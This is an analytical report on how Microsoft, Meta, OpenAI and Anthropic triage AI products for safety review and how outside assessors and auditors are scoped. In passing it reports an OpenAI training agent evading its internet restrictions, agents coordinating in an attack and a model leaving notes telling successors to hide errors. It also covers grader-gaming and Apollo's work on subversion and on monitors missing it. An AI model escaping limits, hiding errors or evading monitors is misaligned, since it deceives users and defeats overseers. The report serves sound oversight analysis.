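Microsoft and Meta keep adding AI to search engines, office software and social networks, so they can't examine every product as closely as a company that releases a few major models a year. Microsoft alone put nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features through review in the year to June 2026. Both companies triage products by expected risk and give only some a full review. This saves experts' time, but it leaves the first decision about how much scrutiny a product needs to someone other than the experts, often a member of the team that wants to launch it.

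### Two ways to sort wrongly

The initial sorting can send a harmless product to the experts, which wastes their time, or a dangerous one down the fast path, where nobody looks closely. Companies soon notice when harmless products go to the experts, because the experts complain and launches run late. They may not notice a dangerous product on the fast path until somebody gets hurt. The complaints therefore push companies towards more lenient sorting.

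In a hypothetical example of how this can go wrong, a company launches 1,000 products in a year, ten of which are dangerous. A cautious initial screening sends nine of the ten to the experts, along with a fifth of the harmless products. The experts find that about 22 of every 23 products they receive are harmless, so the company makes the screening less cautious. The experts then receive half as many harmless products, but only six of the dangerous ones.

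| Invented example | Cautious sort | Relaxed sort |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products sent to experts | 9 | 6 |
| Harmless products sent to experts | 198 | 99 |
| Dangerous products on the fast path | 1 | 4 |
| Harmless products on the fast path | 792 | 891 |

After the change, the system misses four dangerous products a year instead of one. The increase is easy to overlook because about 90% of products take the fast path and 99.6% of those are harmless. If the experts spot-checked the fast path by fully reviewing 50 of its products, chosen at random, they would have only about a one-in-five chance of picking any of the four.

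### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses programme

Microsoft set up its Sensitive Uses programme in 2017 to review high-impact uses of AI. According to the 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, employees must report a use to the programme if they can reasonably foresee that it, or its misuse, could do any of the following:

- affect somebody's legal status or opportunities in life, as a system that prioritises access to healthcare might
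- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict people's human rights, as cameras in public spaces might if they discouraged protest

Unlike OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk, these triggers don't require the harm to be measurable. A chatbot update that encouraged rash decisions, as GPT-4o's did in 2025, could qualify as a risk of psychological injury without any test score. But someone on the product team has to foresee the harm and report it.

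Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says the reviewers have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, law, social science and several other fields. For especially difficult cases, they can turn to a Sensitive Uses Panel, which adds experts in subjects such as human rights and privacy. The reviewers can set requirements stricter than Microsoft's ordinary rules. Microsoft also claims to have declined to build and deploy some applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* (2023).

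Microsoft has partly automated the initial sorting of generative AI products. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, employees answer a small set of factual questions about a product, and software then assigns the requirements that fit the answers. Microsoft has added quality checks on the results.

Factual questions are sensible because an engineer may not know whether a product threatens human rights, but does know whether it remembers earlier conversations, and someone else can check the answer. But a questionnaire can only cover features that someone has already linked to a risk. Microsoft's Emerging Technologies programme, which began in 2025, partly addresses this by studying new abilities, such as memory and operating a computer, before formal policy covers them.

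### What the case counts show

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team had received more than 900 submissions since 2019 by the time of its 2024 report, including 300 in 2023. The total had passed 1,900 by the 2026 report, with over 450 submissions between July 2025 and June 2026, or about nine a week. That leaves roughly 550 for the 18 months in between, or about 370 a year.

Microsoft's reviews of generative AI have grown faster, from more than 1,300 in 2024 to nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. Many of the 2024 submissions came from teams putting a newer model into an existing product. Such upgrades may rarely raise new questions about rights or injury, which could explain the difference. But the figures would look the same if teams were overlooking more of the uses they should report.

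Even fewer products get the most intensive testing. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks products to find weaknesses, carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

Generative AI accounted for nearly 70% of the Sensitive Uses team's cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. In the latest period, more than 30% of cases involved agents or other software that acts with some independence. Health and life sciences produced more cases than any other field in 2024, and these projects often met two of the triggers.

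In the 2026 report, nearly 30% of the 450 cases were custom products built for particular customers. Healthcare and life sciences made up nearly 21% of those custom products, or about 28 cases.

These counts classify cases by technology and industry, not by type of risk, so they can't show whether experts spend longer on false medical advice than on cyberattacks. They also leave out dangerous products that nobody reported, which matter most for judging triage. Microsoft could estimate how many there are by giving a random sample of unreported products the full review, and could publish how many should have gone to the experts.

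In the reports' case study of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, reviewers concentrated on technical dangers such as hidden instructions in the material it reads. For Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, one concern was that people leave out important details. Someone with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which can raise the risk of a blood clot. Microsoft had more than 250 clinicians help evaluate the product. At least in the cases Microsoft chose to publish, experts considered both technical dangers and ones that anybody can picture.

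Measurements can still mislead the reviewers of such products. Smart Impression drafts summaries of radiologists' findings. Microsoft reports that by the end of the tool's public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged. But a doctor may accept a draft because it is right or because they trust the software too much. Microsoft's reviewers know about this problem and often look for ways to reduce overreliance on health products.

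Microsoft has also written rules to address people becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots, a risk that is still hard to measure. Its new Sensitive Interactions Policy requires teams to prevent humanlike behaviour and help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people. Microsoft and outside groups are still discussing how to measure whether such protections work. The policy is evidence against the idea that companies neglect whatever they can't measure, but it doesn't show how much time reviewers spend applying it.

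### Products that bypassed the joint safety board

A review board can triage only the products that reach it. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release, but according to several accounts, some products bypassed it.

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without telling them, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft reportedly went ahead without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central.

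Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in 2026. According to Courthouse News, she said Sam Altman once told the directors that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the safety board, when only one had.

According to Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. She said this was incorrect and that she did not believe he was telling the truth.

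Musk's lawyer made a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo, which may be the same episode. Piedmont Exedra reports that he asked a governance expert to suppose that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. The expert replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct. The expert was judging a hypothetical, so the reply is not evidence that the events happened.

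This testimony warrants some caution because McCauley was one of the directors who removed Altman in 2023, and Musk runs a rival AI company. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict does not settle what Altman said about safety reviews, because Musk was suing over whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission.

If the accounts are right, neither the Deployment Safety Board's expertise nor the way it divided its time affected these products. Complete recordings of its meetings might not have revealed the problem. An investigator could find it only by comparing everything the companies launched or tested on the public with everything the board approved.

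OpenAI's directors could have made the same comparison if they had received the board's decisions directly instead of relying on Altman's account. A software lock that blocked a launch until the board had recorded its approval might work even better. OpenAI's Control Room, built after the Hugging Face incident, now does something similar for research jobs. But for the test in India, Microsoft would have had to install the lock in Bing and give a board it shared with another company the power to open it.

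### Meta's instant decisions

At Meta, a product's initial screening may also be its final review. For years, people did nearly all the checks on whether new features on Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that internal company documents showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of all its risk assessments.

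Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision". The decision lists the risks the AI identified and the requirements the team must meet before launch, according to TipRanks, which summarised the NPR report. People can still review a project if it raises new risks or its team asks for a review, but they no longer do so by default.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents, however, covered sensitive subjects such as AI safety and risks to young people, as well as critical updates to Meta's algorithms. Both descriptions could be accurate, because many changes to an important algorithm are minor. But if the questionnaire helps decide which changes are low-risk, Meta can't defend the system without showing how often it misclassifies high-risk changes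 as low-risk.

Some former staff doubted that product teams would answer the questions well. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant problems. Another former executive warned that launching more products with less scrutiny would increase the risks.

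Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She argued that companies that want both speed and quality have to use more AI, because there is a limit to how much people can do in the time available. But according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*, she also wanted people to check the systems.

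Harbath's position seems the most reasonable. A tired reviewer with a long queue may do worse than software that reads every answer, and The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks using AI* reports Meta's claim that language models are beginning to outperform people in some policy areas. But human reviewers make different mistakes from one another, so one may catch what another misses. A single automated system can make the same mistake about every similar product, much as one ethics board can repeat an omission across twenty hospitals.

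Meta also told NPR that it audits automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. This is the right kind of check, but its value depends on how many projects the auditors examine. It also depends on whether they look beyond the questionnaire, because auditors who read only the team's answers will miss whatever the team left out.

According to TechRepublic, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to conduct some of these reviews, covering the privacy of product updates, since 2012. Meta says it has invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme, but neither the requirement nor the spending shows how thoroughly it reviews a particular product.

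Products in the European Union still go through a separate review process. If that process involves more human scrutiny, Meta could compare the problems it finds in the same feature under each process. That comparison would be better evidence than Meta's assurances or its former employees' fears.

In October 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta was laying off employees who had monitored risks to users' privacy. Meta had told staff that automated checks were replacing much of the manual work. The cuts may be justified if the software works well, but they would make it harder to bring back human review if the audits found serious mistakes.

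### Chatbot rules that people approved

Human review at Meta has also failed badly. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. The rules allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the examples were wrong and inconsistent with the company's policies.

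This counts against a simple version of the law of triviality, in which reviewers scrutinise whatever they understand best. Nobody needs technical training to see what is wrong with a chatbot flirting with a child, so that passage should have been among the first they questioned.

Parkinson might reply that the reviewers had to approve a very long document. As with Jordan's committee and the code reviewers, having so much to review may have left them little attention for each item. Each department may also have checked the parts closest to its own work and assumed that another would deal with children's safety. Or the reviewers may have read the passage, discussed it at length and made a terrible decision. Reuters reported who approved the rules, but not how long anyone spent on them.

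More automation might not have prevented this, because the mistake was in Meta's own rules. A system that checked the chatbots against those rules would have passed the conversations.

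## Outside assessors and auditors: what they are asked to examine

An outsider might have objected to Meta's chatbot rules if someone had asked one to read them. AI developers now let some outside assessors, independent organisations that check safety claims, examine their models and records and interview their staff. Each assessor's agreement limits which questions it can pursue, much as an agenda limits what a safety review board considers.

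### Testing a model, checking a claim, auditing a process

Outside scrutiny can take several forms, as an incident at OpenAI illustrates. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training there got around its internet restrictions. Someone testing the model would find out whether it could do this. Someone assessing a safety claim would look for evidence against the company's own argument, which in this case assumed that the agent could not reach the live internet. An auditor of the company's process would check whether staff had followed their own rules, including the rule to pause a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert.

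A good result on one of these checks is weak evidence about the others. Staff can follow every rule and still release a dangerous model if the rules are poor. And an auditor examining a harmless model can't see whether staff would have stopped a dangerous one.

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that evaluators have typically sent questions to a model through an external interface, without access to the developer's live internal systems. Even this limited testing can be incomplete. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute could not properly verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they worked.

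Testing a finished model also comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the agents' activity, so a pre-release test would probably not have covered it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model.

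### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation's scope can matter as much as the investigators' skill. After the Hugging Face attack, two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days. They had only two days at first, but OpenAI invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

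The investigating team concentrated on 7 to 13 July, according to its statement of scope, reposted by beSpacific (2026). It did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation, so its scope excluded the question of why the warnings in May and June did not stop the tests. An investigator could pursue that question largely through interviews and emails. The team instead studied a technically much harder subject, how hundreds of AI agents had behaved and cooperated.

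Even within that scope, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. The investigators had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### OpenAI's four agreements

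On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, who will mainly examine the alignment of models and the safeguards around them during training and internal use. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by Zvi and in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected models and intermediate versions, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
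| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and some researchers |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, so that researchers can find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

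All four assignments OpenAI has given outside assessors concern difficult technical questions. But Zvi points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their work therefore won't cover how the Safety Advisory Group handles the evidence it receives.

METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

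Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second, of about eight weeks, for early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results inform decisions to release models. The second assessment comes closest of all the work planned under the four agreements to examining how a review board uses its evidence.

The assessors also have different rights to publish. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. If evidence is removed, Apollo can explain how that affects its conclusions.

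Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work could still make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less reassurance.

### Apollo's four claims about subversion

Apollo's assignment is a good example of an agreement that directs scrutiny to a danger people find hard to measure or even define. Apollo is looking for subversion, which it defines as a model's attempts to undermine the methods people use to align or control it or its successors. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published in October, the organisation argued that developers must be able to make four claims with confidence if they are to continue safely:

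- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
- The developer would detect reasoning about subversion.

These claims depend on one another. A clean record during internal use is reassuring only if monitoring works. Suppose a model makes three attempts at subversion, and monitors have the same independent chance of catching each one. All three will escape notice 0.1% of the time if that chance is 90%, and about 73% of the time if it is 10%. Real attempts may not be independent, because a model that has learned to evade a monitor once may be able to do it again.

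Tests have a similar weakness if models recognise them, so Apollo will also examine training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that its earlier work with OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

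The wording of the last claim changed between October and November. Apollo first wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected", but under the agreement it will assess whether such reasoning would be "detectable". The difference could matter because in the Hugging Face attack, the agents' reasoning was detectable but OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring elsewhere. Apollo may still examine what was actually detected, because it will have access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged.

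Six Apollo staff will spend four months on these questions, a serious commitment to a subject few people understand. It came about because someone wrote the subject into an agreement. It is easier to give a specialist team one hard problem than to get a general committee to spend a long time on it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

In September 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

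Many AI safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of this. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can interview, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

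These limits could do more damage than a missing dataset, because they may keep assessors from facts that only one employee knows. The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack would have been excellent interviewees, but an outsider might not know to ask for them. An employee with a similar worry now may hesitate to approach an assessor who has to tell OpenAI.

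Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, but if it doesn't, readers may learn only that information is missing.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. Different terms can be reasonable, since someone studying a model's internals needs different access from someone reviewing tests. The stronger objection is that OpenAI can decide which information and people an assessor needs before the assessor has had a chance to work that out.

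According to Zvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. The three had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. As former employees, the three may have a grievance, but they also knew first-hand how OpenAI works with outsiders.

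OpenAI replied that standards for embedded evaluations do not yet exist, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking key safety claims.

This is a reasonable defence of a pilot, and all four assessors may well find something useful. But it does not explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Altman had promised, especially since Anthropic had begun giving METR much broader access a month earlier.

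### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. METR can therefore criticise how Anthropic follows its own rules, as well as how its models behave.

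Anthropic's other assessors have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers of access, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

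Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Evaluators can also have other conflicts of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do careful work, but it has more to lose from a damaging report than a nonprofit that funds its own evaluations.

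Some evidence suggests that outside reviews find problems Anthropic did not know about. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But a useful review of one safeguard does little to protect against the failure of another. The break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured tests began the month after METR's review.

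METR raised a more important challenge when it suggested that Anthropic might already have crossed its AI research threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had. The review may have influenced that declaration, but the company gave other reasons, so the timing alone doesn't show whether it did.

A company can welcome reviews without changing much in response. To make the effect of a review easier to see, Charnock and colleagues propose that the developer respond publicly after an assessor publishes its findings. The developer would state which recommendations it intends to adopt and how, then report regularly on its progress. The assessor would take serious or unresolved concerns to the board of directors or a similar body.

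### Auditors inside the company

A company could also set up an internal audit function, a team that checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that listed companies and financial firms routinely have one. Direct reporting matters because summaries prepared by managers can leave out bad news, as they did at BP.

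Internal auditors would have to decide which parts of the company to examine. Gomez and colleagues compare three levels of audit:

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings become outdated | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, the validity of tests, and safeguards built into the model | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, security and incident response | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
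| Governance | Board oversight, safety committees, escalation and powers to override decisions | Slowly | Low | Low |

Before the Hugging Face attack, model-level auditors might have asked whether OpenAI's hacking test measured hacking skill accurately. System-level auditors might have noticed that the company was not monitoring its research agents closely. Governance-level auditors could have asked what a team should do if it saw agents passing notes, and whether anyone had the authority to stop the test. They could also have examined the Safety Advisory Group, which none of OpenAI's four outside assessors will do.

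The table reflects Gomez and colleagues' judgement rather than measurements. They rate governance audits as cheap, with little need for AI specialists and little disruption to a product launch. A company might choose these audits for those reasons even if it was most uncertain about the model. Auditing all three levels would reduce this risk, but they rate the cost as high.

Auditors normally prioritise the organisation's main risks, and the board approves their plan. This makes better use of their time than visiting every department. But if the auditors take their list of risks from the company's safety policy, they may repeat its omissions. They also need to work quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit could come after three new releases.

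Staff auditors can see sensitive material with less risk of a leak, but they may hesitate to criticise their employer. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an internal head of audit with outside specialists. This could work better if the outsiders can choose some of the questions than if they only supply technical help with questions the company has chosen.

### The White House Accord and Illinois SB 315

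Governments have also begun to ask for outside checks. In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic describes the accord's pledge on outside checks as a promise to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". OpenAI describes it as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls, and says its four agreements support it.

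These descriptions leave companies a lot of freedom. An evaluator who tests one safeguard and an auditor who investigates whether staff obey the safety policy could both count as independent outsiders, though they would examine different things. If a company can pick either one, its choice determines which kind of failure an outsider is likely to find.

Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of measures against them. Each year they must also hire a third party for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section".

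The audit requirement focuses on whether the company has complied, which doesn't establish whether its models are safe. For the provision about third parties, an auditor might only need to confirm that the company has described its approach, which would not show whether it chose capable assessors or gave them enough access. The European Union's code of practice focuses more on the models themselves. It calls for developers who sign it to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models.

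### Will auditors end up checking paperwork?

A compliance auditor needs a rule and evidence of whether people followed it. That evidence is easy to find for procedural matters, such as whether a committee met or an executive signed a report, but much harder to find when the question is whether a model is concealing its abilities. If companies know that auditors will check procedural matters every year, their own reviewers may start spending more time on them too.

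Experience in other fields gives some reason to worry about what outside assessors examine. An auditor who read only the forms at BP's Texas City refinery would have thought it much safer than it was. Federal inspectors used injury rates as a guide, and medical ethics boards raised questions about consent more reliably than questions about the balance of risks and benefits.

None of these cases isolates the effect of auditing, and the ethics boards were reviewing studies rather than preparing for an audit. A better study would compare how similar organisations divided their attention before and after compliance audits began. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking, and food and drug manufacturing. This shows that outsiders can work inside companies with sensitive operations, but not whether they focus on the most important risks.

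Besides reading forms, an auditor at OpenAI, for example, could choose 50 monitoring alerts at random, find out who read each one and how long they took to act, and judge whether the response was sensible. The auditor could also stage a harmless escape attempt to see whether it produced an alert. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar checks of whether monitoring covers the activity that matters and reliably flags harmful behaviour, and whether staff escalate and review the flags properly.

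This kind of audit takes longer and needs people who understand the technology. The passages of SB 315 that Charnock and colleagues quote do not specify how deep the annual audit must go, and the company hires the auditor. A company that wants a cheap audit could therefore look for an auditor who will only read the policy and count the signatures.
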